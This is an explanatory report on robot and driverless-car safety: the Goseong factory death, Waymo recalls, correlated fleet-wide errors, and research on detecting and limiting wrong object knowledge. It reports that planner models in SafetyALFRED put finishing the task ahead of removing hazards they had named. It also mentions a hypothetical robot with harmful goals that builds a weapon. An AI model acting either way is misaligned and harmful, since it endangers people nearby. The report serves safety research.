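In November 2023, an industrial robot killed a man at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a company that installs such robots and had come to check whether this one was working properly. *South Korea robot crushes man to death* (Sarkar, 2023) reported that the robot had mistaken him for a box of vegetables. *Robotic arm crushes man to death in South Korean vegetable packing factory* (Global News, 2023) gave a similar account, citing local reports.

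Police gave a different account. According to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), the head of the investigation said the machine did not use advanced AI and simply moved boxes onto pallets. Another officer, who spoke anonymously, said it was "clearly not" a case of a robot confusing a human with a box. Security footage showed the man holding a box near the machine, and the officer thought the box had probably triggered it.

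On this evidence, the claim that the robot mistook the man for a box is the press's description. If the officer was right about the trigger, the sensor correctly detected a box, and the machine had no representation of the man. The case still resembles an unmet precondition, because the rule "pick up any box that arrives" is safe only when nobody is within reach, and the machine apparently did not check for that. But police were still investigating possible technical defects and human error when they made these statements, so the statements do not establish the cause.

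### Waymo's recalls and freeway pause

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has had one recall in which object knowledge was clearly part of the cause. In 2024 it recalled its cars after one drove into a utility pole in Phoenix. The software could give a pole a low damage score, underestimating the harm of hitting it, and the risk arose where the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the road. The score was inaccurate and the map was incomplete, but there is no sign that either had once been right and later became outdated. In 2025 Waymo issued another recall over collisions with gates and chains. A chain across a driveway is thin, so the cars may have failed to detect it rather than misjudged the effect of hitting it.

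The incidents at freeway closures look more like cases of outdated knowledge. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. As Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets.

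A lane that was open yesterday and is blocked by cones today presents the same problem as the blocked corridor. An old map could have led the cars into the closure, but they could also have detected the cones and misinterpreted them, or recognized the closure and chosen a bad way out. Which of these happened is not clear from the public accounts, so outdated knowledge is only a plausible contributor. Waymo said that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions.

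The problem's recurrence is more worrying. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May, and in June it filed a recall that described its vehicles entering closed work zones more than a dozen times (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The problem came back after service resumed later in the year.

None of this makes Waymo's cars more dangerous than human drivers overall. Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. Loupia (2026) reports this figure in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* but cautions about the method. Waymo puts the reduction at 82%, which implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

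The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research organisation, independently reached a similar estimate after studying about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an injury crash rate 81% lower than that of human drivers. The rate for all crashes that a person would normally report to the police was 68% lower. The difference varied a lot by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, the rate was 4% higher.

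These figures count crashes from every cause, so they do not show how many involved wrong knowledge. The IIHS also warned that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion, partly because companies other than Waymo do not publish their mileage. A good record on city streets is also weak evidence about the safety of a robot arm in a kitchen.

### When a whole fleet shares one mistake

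An average injury rate also doesn't show how accidents cluster. Suppose each of 10,000 household robots has a 1% chance of a certain wrong belief, so the average number affected is 100. If the errors are independent, the actual number will be about 100, give or take 10, and more than 150 is practically impossible. If all the robots run the same model and the mistake is in the model, there is a 99% chance that none is affected and a 1% chance that all 10,000 are.

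Most real fleets would fall somewhere in between, because robots share a model but learn about different homes. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two robots' mistakes, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means that they always make the same mistake. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is

$$\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]}$$

With $n = 10{,}000$ robots and $p = 0.01$, this gives:

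| Correlation $\rho$ | Average number affected | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 315 |
| 1 | 100 | 995 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice by comparing two robots, makes the spread ten times as wide. A developer who tests a few robots and finds them mostly independent could still be badly wrong about the fleet.

How far a mistake spreads depends on where the knowledge is stored. An outdated record of one family's mug in a robot's episodic memory affects only that robot, unless robots pool their memories. A rule in the model's weights, such as "bottles with this label are glass", is the same in every robot that runs the model. If the manufacturer switches to thin plastic, the rule becomes wrong for every robot that handles the new bottle. Similarly, if a road changes, a map shared by a fleet of cars becomes wrong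 for every car that drives there.

In the burn example, a robot with the wrong belief had a 1 in 200 chance of causing a burn each time it lifted the mug. If each robot lifts such a mug once a day, 100 affected robots cause a burn every two days on average, while 10,000 cause 50 a day. With 10,000 robots, the shared fault causes about 50 burns if the company stops it within a day and about 700 if stopping it takes two weeks.

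Sharing a model also has advantages. Fifty burns on the first day are much easier to notice than a burn every two days among unrelated faults, and one correction can repair every robot, without a visit to a garage if it is a software update. But someone has to know what to change. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the November recalls over closed lanes and police hand signals covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles, although The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871. Waymo was still developing the remedy for the closed lanes when it filed that recall.

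### Could the harm reach catastrophic scale?

The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026) argues that robots controlled by large general-purpose models pose serious new risks. The institute, a new nonprofit, is raising money to build up research on the subject. It calculates that companies have raised more than $18.7 billion to build such models, while dedicated funding for their safety is close to zero. It expects strong economic pressure to deploy these models widely, and warns that as fleets grow, one compromised model or update channel would affect many robots at once.

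Current models fail at 10 to 20% of tasks in controlled benchmarks, but developers must fix these failures before anyone will buy the robots. The institute therefore worries more about models that do very well in tests and then cause unexpected harm in use. A model whose knowledge was correct during testing but later became outdated can cause this kind of harm. The common precaution of releasing new software to a few robots first would not catch the problem, because the software stays the same while the world changes.

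However, the institute's most extreme example is a robot that gathers parts for a weapon, builds it and places it in a crowd. That robot has harmful goals, either because someone hijacked it or because its training went wrong. A robot with false beliefs about bottles drops them, but it doesn't then look for other ways to hurt people. The institute lists accidental harm separately and says much less about it.

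For accidents alone to become a catastrophe, a large number of robots would have to make the same mistake at about the same time, with enough energy to kill and no safe way to stop. Robots that share a model could realistically make the same mistake, but they are less likely to make it at the same time, because most changes in objects spread gradually. A redesigned bottle reaches homes over weeks or months, so the first accidents give warning of the rest. Some changes happen everywhere at once, however. The first icy morning of winter reduces friction under every delivery robot in a city, and all of them could misjudge their braking distance that morning.

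The damage a robot's mistake can do depends partly on how much energy the robot controls. Ten thousand household robots that spill coffee could cause thousands of burns, which would be serious for the people hurt, but one burn would not lead to others. Driverless trucks, or robots that handle chemicals or run parts of a power grid, could do far more damage per mistake, and one failure might cause others. Engineers usually add independent protection to these systems, such as pressure valves and physical barriers, that works even when the robot's knowledge is wrong. That protection might weaken if robots also maintained it.

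Accidents so far give little reason to expect a catastrophe. The deaths in Tempe and Goseong each involved one machine and one victim, and the repeated freeway closures, the clearest example of a shared flaw, led to no reported injuries. However, a few years of data from a few thousand cars cannot rule out a rare event in a fleet of millions. A catastrophe from outdated object knowledge alone seems unlikely with the robots now in use. It is more plausible if an attacker controls the update channel, because the attacker can give every robot the same false information and time it to do the most harm.

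## Detecting wrong knowledge and limiting the damage

A wrong belief about an object often causes a mismatch between what a robot expects and what it measures. If the robot notices the mismatch early enough, it can stop, move more carefully or correct the belief. Some mistakes produce no mismatch until someone is hurt, so the robot also needs safeguards that don't depend on its beliefs.

### Comparing the expected load with the measured one

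Suppose a robot believes that the simulated mug from Xu's study is empty. It expects a load of 0.16 N, the weight of 16.5 g. The mug actually contains coffee and weighs 186.1 g, so the force sensor in the robot's wrist reads about 1.8 N. The difference is the prediction error:

$$e = F_{\text{measured}} - F_{\text{expected}} = 1.826 - 0.162 \approx 1.66\ \text{N}$$

A slow first lift can reveal this error before the mug leaves the table. The robot gradually increases its upward pull, and an empty mug should come free at 0.16 N. If the mug has not moved once the pull exceeds that value, it is heavier than expected or stuck, and the robot can still let go safely. Lifting slowly also gives the robot time to react. If it takes 0.2 seconds to respond, its hand rises 4 mm at a steady 2 cm/s. If the hand instead accelerates from rest at 2 m/s², it rises 4 cm and reaches 0.4 m/s before the robot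 responds.

Force readings fluctuate, so the robot has to ignore small errors and stop only above some threshold. Suppose the random error in a reading follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 N, and 50 of every 1,000 mugs are full. Three possible thresholds then give these results per 1,000 lifts:

| Robot stops if the extra load exceeds | False stops with empty mugs | Full mugs missed |
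|---|---|---|
| 0.5 N | 151 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 N | 22 | 5 |
| 1.5 N | 1 | 19 |

The best choice depends on how bad each mistake is. If missing a full mug is as bad as 100 false stops, 0.5 N is the best of the three, but if it is only as bad as ten, 1 N is better. False stops also tempt people to weaken the alarm. Uber's system in the Tempe crash waited a second before emergency braking because of false stops.

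Improving the measurements helps more than adjusting the threshold. If the robot holds still and averages four independent readings, the standard deviation halves. With a threshold of 1 N, both false stops and missed mugs then fall below one per 1,000 lifts.

This kind of monitoring needs a prediction to compare with the measurement. A VLA that outputs only movements does not predict the load, so engineers have to add something that does. The mismatch also has to appear before the harm occurs. A cracked glass weighs the same as an intact one, and the gripper's readings look normal until the glass breaks. A robot that can't measure temperature may also detect no mismatch when the hazard is heat, as with the hot burner.

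### More caution when the world model is wrong

A world model predicts far more than a load, so it is harder to decide how a robot should respond to its errors. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes a method that makes a robot more cautious as its model's predictions get worse. The method builds on a safety filter, a program that checks each planned action and replaces it with a safer one if necessary.

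The filter relies on a value function $V(z)$, which scores a situation $z$ by how close the robot will come to failure even if it acts as safely as possible from then on. A negative score means the robot can no longer avoid failure. The robot learns this function by practising inside its world model. If the model wrongly predicts that a vase will stay upright during a movement, the value function will rate that movement as safe.

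Here $z$ is the model's compact internal description of what the cameras show. At each step, the robot compares the description it predicted, $\hat{z}_t$, with the one it infers from the new images:

$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat{z}_t \rVert$$

From its recent errors, the robot calculates a radius $q$ that should cover about 80% of them. It then looks at every description within that distance of its next prediction and uses the worst score it finds:

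$$\bar{V}(\hat{z}_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat{z}_{t+1} \rVert \le \min(q,\, q_{\max})} V(z)$$

If this score is at or below a small safety margin, the filter takes over. When the predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely interferes. The share of past errors that the radius has to cover rises by 4 percentage points when a new error falls outside it and drops by 1 point when one falls inside. One error outside the radius therefore offsets four inside, which keeps the long-run share of errors outside it at about 20%.

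The maximum radius $q_{\max}$ involves the same trade-off as the alarm threshold for the mug. If it is too large, the robot guards against physically impossible situations and intervenes too often, but if it is too small, the robot misses real errors. Cao and Bansal set it from the errors in earlier runs, using 100 runs for their simulated arm.

They also prove a limit on how often the errors can exceed the radius. With the settings for that arm, there is at least a 95% chance that the errors exceed it in no more than $30\% + 17/T$ of the steps in a run of $T$ steps. For a run of 100 steps, the limit is 47%, which is weak. The limit also covers errors rather than accidents, and it assumes that new runs resemble the earlier ones, although the filter's interventions may make them different.

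The experiments are more informative than the proof. Cao and Bansal compared their method with three other filters:

- **LatentSafe** has no way to adapt its value function during use.
- **ACoFi** adjusts its safety threshold when the value function disagrees with the estimates that trained it.
- **UNISafe** makes several predictions with a group of models, called an ensemble, and treats a situation as unsafe when they disagree too much.

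In a simulated driving task, a slippery patch made a car travel 1.5 times as fast as it had in training. UNISafe's ensemble hardly reacted because its members made similar wrong predictions. ACoFi's check did not react in time either, because both numbers it compared came from the same faulty model. The other filters let the car hit an obstacle. The new method's prediction error rose sharply when the car entered the patch, and the filter steered the car away.

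A simulated robot arm then had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the world model had only its natural errors, the new method had the fewest failures. The researchers also made the mismatch worse by changing the model's time step or feeding it delayed images. In these tests, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often left the task unfinished. The new method had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi.

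UNISafe probably stalled because it treats unfamiliar situations as dangerous. Cao and Bansal suggest that its ensemble disagreed more often here than in the driving task because the images, actions and contacts were more varied. Whenever the ensemble disagreed, a backup policy took control and often led the arm into other unfamiliar situations from which it could not recover. The new method responds to how wrong the model has been, so normal control resumes once the arm has backed away from the vase and the score has risen.

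Judging the filters only by failures would therefore have favoured a robot that often left its task unfinished. Cao and Bansal point out that an unfinished task is less serious than a broken vase, because the robot can still continue. But that depends on what the robot is holding when it stalls, since a robot holding a tilted mug of coffee could spill it.

They also tested the filters on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The arm replayed recorded movements, some of which normally missed. When the images arrived ten steps (about two-thirds of a second) late, the best of the other filters prevented half as many misses as the new method. UNISafe did well when the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, but it could not stall in these tests because the movements came from recordings.

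None of these tests changed an object's properties. The slippery patch comes closest, and there the car visibly moved faster. A mug full of coffee looks the same as an empty one until it moves differently than predicted, so during a slow lift this filter would react later than a force sensor.

### Correcting the belief during the task

A safety filter makes a robot more careful but doesn't correct its knowledge. *Open-World Law-to-Action* (Mabrok, October 2026) presents a method that corrects a robot's knowledge of doors, drawers, lids and taps while the robot is using them. A vision-language model first guesses from a picture how each part moves, how far it travels, what resists it and what might lock it. The robot then pushes the part and updates these guesses.

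With this method, the robot never treats the VLM's guesses about what resists a part's movement as certain. It gives each possible feature, such as a spring, a probability between 5% and 95%. If the VLM wrongly guesses that a feature is present, evidence more than 19 times as likely without the feature as with it (0.95/0.05 = 19) will always overturn that guess. If the robot rounded the guesses to yes or no, no amount of evidence could overturn them. For soft-close doors, the VLM gave a 45% chance that the door had a damper. When the robot rounded this down to "no damper", it succeeded in 73 of 80 attempts. When it kept the 45% and used touch to decide, it succeeded in all 80.

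A robot can do worse with an overconfident estimate than with no estimate. In Mabrok's tests on 114 kitchen tasks, the robot succeeded 57 times when it trusted a vision-language model's estimates of how far parts could move, and 80 times when it ignored them. When it trusted the estimates, it moved fast towards a stop it expected to be far away and hit a nearer one. It succeeded 91 times when it used the estimates but treated them as much less certain.

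Touch can mislead a robot too. Suppose a drawer has to be lifted before it slides out. While raising it, the robot feels the weight $w$ plus the friction $F$. If it has only ever moved the drawer upwards, it can't separate the two and may put everything down to friction. Lowering the drawer slowly takes an upward force of $w - F$, but the robot calculates $-(w + F)$. Its force is too low by

$$(w - F) - \big(-(w + F)\big) = 2w$$

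and the drawer drops. In one set of 366 tasks, the robot reached every goal, but it broke a safety rule in 37 of them by lowering a load before it knew the weight. Mabrok's remedy was to let the part sink a little under control first, which separates weight from friction. In a new set of 363 tasks, this raised the number of safe successes from 297 to 313.

A robot cannot resolve some questions by touch. For example, it cannot tell by pulling on a drawer, however often, whether the drawer is jammed or held shut by a catch it has not seen. Once the robot has ruled out every catch it knows about, the method gives an 84% probability that an unseen one is responsible. Only looking again can change that probability. In the simulated kitchens, another look found a particular catch that the robot had missed 28% of the time, so it would take ten unsuccessful looks to lower the probability from 84%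 to below 20%.

In kitchens that were new to it, the robot completed 80% of tasks, compared with 98% when it knew all the relevant parts. These results come entirely from simulation, and in most of the tests the robot applied force directly to the part. In another set of 366 tasks, the same method succeeded 354 times with direct force but only 247 times with a simulated robot arm, whose friction and inertia interfered.

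World models can also use recent experience to correct their predictions. The system in *LeMémoire* condenses its stored observations into 16 numbers that adjust its predictions, without changing the model's weights. In a simulated block-pushing task, the researchers changed physical conditions such as friction and damping beyond the range used in training. The success rate was 72.3% with this memory and 50.3% for the same model trained without it. A single earlier attempt provided most of the improvement in prediction.

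The researchers also measured the harm from records that don't fit the present conditions. When several conditions changed at once, the system succeeded 53.2% of the time with its own records, 40.0% with none and 19.8% with records from a different set of conditions. In another test, the conditions changed every 25 attempts:

| Memory | All attempts | First 5 after a change | Last 10 before the next change |
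|---|---|---|---|
| Last 50 recorded actions | 66.3% | 52.5% | 71.5% |
| All recorded actions | 56.8% | 48.5% | 57.0% |
| Model trained without memory | 51.0% | 49.5% | 55.8% |

Forgetting old records helped, but even the short memory took about nine attempts to recover fully. Straight after a change, when a robot with a newly filled mug most needs to be right, the short memory was only 3 points better than no memory. The 16 numbers seemed to hold little usable information about friction, although they captured damping. On recordings of real robots, the researchers tested only prediction. Records from the same scene reduced the error by 1.3% for one camera, and records from another scene increased it by 0.7%.

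A robot can also use a mismatch to learn what to avoid. Ravie, Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Fool Me Twice*, tested this on a simulated drone that fans, vents and windows blew off course. When the drone drifts too far from its path, the system describes the drift in words and asks a VLM which visible object probably caused it. It then estimates how the disturbance varies around that object and plans around similar objects in future.

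The drone survived 81.8% of its flights with this method, 59.1% when a VLM listed possible dangers in advance, and 40.9% when it only avoided obstacles. The researchers report 25 trials, although these percentages fit 22. With so few trials, a few more or fewer crashes would change the percentages noticeably. Waiting for a disturbance made it easier to find the cause, whereas asking the VLM for dangers every four seconds produced 30 to 40 possible dangers in a 40-second flight, nearly all harmless.

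They also tried the method on a real wheeled robot that lost track of its position near plain bedsheets, which gave its camera nothing to follow. The average time it spent with a poor estimate of its position fell from 8.3 to 3.7 seconds. In both settings, the method works only if the robot survives its first encounter with the hazard and the cause is visible. The robot can also learn to avoid an object without learning when it is dangerous. A drone that learns to avoid fans by their appearance will keep away from one that is switched off, and it will have no warning of a draught with no visible source. PhysMem's tested rules also depend on a first mistake.

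### Recognising a hazard and acting on it

Most of these methods give the robot knowledge it lacked, but a planner may also have the right knowledge and fail to use it, as Farag and colleagues found with written descriptions of homes. In April 2026, Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues measured this gap in *SafetyALFRED*, using simulated kitchen images. They added hazards to ordinary tasks, such as a phone lying in the sink where the robot was about to wash a knife. They asked each model to name any hazard in the scene and, in a separate test, to choose the robot's next action. To pass the second test, the model had to deal with the hazard before continuing the task.

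The results for two of the eleven models, in percent, were:

| Model | Information | Named the hazard | Chose the action to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images | 52.5 | 33.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images and written description | 92.5 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Images | 35.1 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Images and written description | 57.2 | 19.7 |

Accurate descriptions helped both models, so part of the problem was seeing the hazard. But even with a description, Qwen3-VL-32B removed only about a third as many hazards as it named. It planned ordinary steps well enough, choosing the expected action 80.7% of the time when no hazard was present. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the models prioritized finishing the task over safety, and most of the wrong actions did continue the task.

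The recognition scores are inflated, because nearly all the models also reported hazards in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had added none. The researchers also used older models and tested Gemini on only 100 examples because of its cost.

Splitting the work between two copies of a model, with one looking for hazards and passing its answer to the other, which chose the action, raised Qwen3-VL-32B's average score from 19.7% to 32.5%. Its score rose from 0.7% to 71.1% on appliance misuse but fell from 71.2% to 43.7% on fire hazards. Warnings from a separate model can evidently help the planner with hazards it had missed, but they can also make it worse at hazards it already handled.

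### Guards that check a proposed action

A guard is a separate model that checks an action before the robot carries it out. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained two small guards in *EMBGUARD*. Given a camera image and a proposed action in words, the guard has to determine whether the action is risky, name the type of risk and describe the hazard. In one example, a plant stands above a power strip. Moving the power strip is harmless, but watering the plant could cause an electrical accident.

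The training set contained 15,100 pairs, each made up of a computer-generated image and an action. The researchers tested the guards on 329 real photographs. The larger guard judged 54.3% correctly, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.1 and 58.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Choi and colleagues call this competitive, which is fair for a model small enough to answer in 0.7 seconds on a single graphics card, but matching those models is a low standard. On a smaller balanced sample, people scored 85.6% and the guard 50.5%, about what guessing would achieve if half the cases were risky.

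The larger models mostly erred toward false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 83.3% of the harmless cases as risky. Many of these cases were deliberately difficult, with a hazard in view that the proposed action would avoid, so the rate in an ordinary kitchen would probably be lower. But in a separate test on simulated household tasks, only 22.2% of Gemini's alarms were correct, though it detected 88.2% of the risky steps. If a robot stopped at every alarm, most of its stops would be unnecessary.

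A useful warning also has to identify the danger correctly. When Choi and colleagues gave planners the right hazard and the right type of risk, the planners chose a suitable precaution 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.4% when both were wrong. A robot warned only of "fire risk" may turn off the stove when the real problem is a pan handle sticking out over the edge.

Even an excellent guard can make the same mistake as the robot if it sees the same image. Suppose 1 mug in 20 is dangerously full and the planner treats every mug as empty. A guard that independently misses 10% of the full mugs would allow a dangerous lift once in every 200 lifts. But if the coffee is out of view, the guard has no more evidence of it than the planner, and all the dangerous lifts go ahead. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of a lit stove outside the camera's view.

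This kind of guard is therefore most useful when the image shows a danger that the planner misses. To detect a change that the image doesn't show, the guard needs other evidence, such as a force reading, a thermal camera or a record that someone has just poured coffee. The route and battery checks in MemoGuard use such evidence, as do precondition checks on states that the robot can measure. Choi and colleagues did not test their guards on physical robots. The guards also assess actions described in words, so they can't directly check the stream of movements that a VLA outputs.

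### Limits on force and speed

A fixed limit on force or speed does not depend on the robot recognising the object. If the controller cuts off any push above 20 N, it does so whether the robot has classified the task as opening a drawer or closing a cupboard. The limit has to be enforced below the planner and the learned policy, where neither can raise it. A limit looked up by object type (2 N for glass, 20 N for metal) fails when the robot mistakes glass for metal.

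Speed has a particularly strong effect on a collision, because the energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

A speed limit softens a collision and leaves more time to detect a wrong prediction. Suppose the moving part of a robot arm and its load behave like a 4 kg mass. Their kinetic energy is 2 J at 1 m/s but only 0.125 J at 0.25 m/s. If the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², it travels 20 cm before stopping from the higher speed and about 3 cm from the lower one.

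When Mabrok's robot first tries to open a part, it pushes only slightly harder than ordinary friction would require. If the part doesn't move, that is evidence that it is locked. The limited force also keeps the part from flying open if a catch suddenly gives way.

The robot's speed limit works differently because it depends on what the robot believes. It allows the speed

$$v \le \max\left(v_c, \sqrt{2a\,d}\right)$$

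where $v_c$ is a slow creeping speed, $a$ is how hard the robot can brake, and $d$ is the remaining distance that it is 99% sure is free. Suppose the robot can brake at 0.5 m/s² and is 99% sure that a drawer has at least 10 cm left to travel. It may then move at up to 0.32 m/s. If a box behind the drawer blocks it after 2 cm, the robot can hit the box at 0.28 m/s. Mabrok proves that the chance of a hard impact is at most 1%, but only if the robot's beliefs about the stop are right.

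This belief-based limit can still help. In tests on simulated valves, a version of the robot that acted on its best guess broke a safety limit in 20% of its attempts, mostly by hitting a stop too fast, while the full version never did. But a robot with badly outdated knowledge also needs a fixed limit. Safe Stochastic Explorer widens its safe area in small steps, but it likewise depends on a model of the danger, which could be wrong.

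Fixed limits also have weaknesses. Somebody has to choose the limit, and it may be too high for a cracked glass. It may also be too low. The wet, full mug needs 4.4 N per finger during a brisk lift, so a robot limited to 3 N can't pick it up, and the mug stays safely on the table. But if the robot is already carrying a full mug when the outside gets wet, the same limit stops it from tightening its grip, and the mug may fall. Limits also have to work alongside measures against heat, such as keeping a hot mug level and away from people.

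### When a repair creates a new danger

After an accident or a near miss, developers usually want to correct the robot's knowledge permanently. Suppose a robot grips with 2.5 N per finger, which is enough to hold a full, dry mug. One day the mug is wet and slips, so the developers retrain the robot to grip with 5 N. The robot can now hold the wet mug, but it crushes disposable cups that buckle at 3 N. Any test it passed with those cups before the update is no longer valid.

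This problem is much more frequent in robots that keep learning after they leave the factory. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that let humanoid robots change their own policies, perception, memories, planning and models of their bodies. These parts depend on one another, so a change to one can affect the rest. For example, adding a new skill to the robot's memory may require a change in how it controls its arms.

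The survey finds that existing systems do not explicitly ensure that an update preserves the abilities on which safety depends, and that current safeguards largely overlook changes to the robot's body, such as wear or a new part. It proposes four measures, including a "safety-regression rate", for tracking a robot throughout its life instead of testing it once. No standard benchmark yet tracks robots this way when their conditions keep changing.

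Repeating the old safety tests after every update is an obvious precaution, but it takes a lot of work. To be 95% confident that a robot crushes fewer than 1 cup in 1,000, developers need about 3,000 trials without a crushed cup, because $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$. At one minute per trial, that takes 50 hours for one kind of cup. A robot that updates itself every night could not finish this test between updates.

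Nguyen and colleagues suggest using a world model to check each update before it reaches the robot, with people overseeing the process. This would be much faster, but they warn that the check is only as reliable as the model behind it. If the model wrongly predicts how thin plastic responds to pressure, the stronger grip would pass the check. Developers would need to test the model against real cups first, and again whenever the cups change.

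Updates can also disrupt the monitoring itself. In the filter by Cao and Bansal, the maximum radius for the simulated arm was 2.0, based on the errors of one particular world model. Retraining that model would change its internal descriptions, so a distance of 2.0 might no longer mean the same thing. The filter could then become too lax or too sensitive without any change to its settings, and engineers would have to recalibrate it.

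Small, separate changes make these problems easier to manage. The survey finds that developers increasingly put new knowledge into small, removable modules instead of altering a robot's main model. If the stronger grip starts crushing cups, developers can remove its module without waiting to retrain the main model. This restores the old grip, which risks dropping a wet mug, so they still need a version that can tell the mug from the cup.
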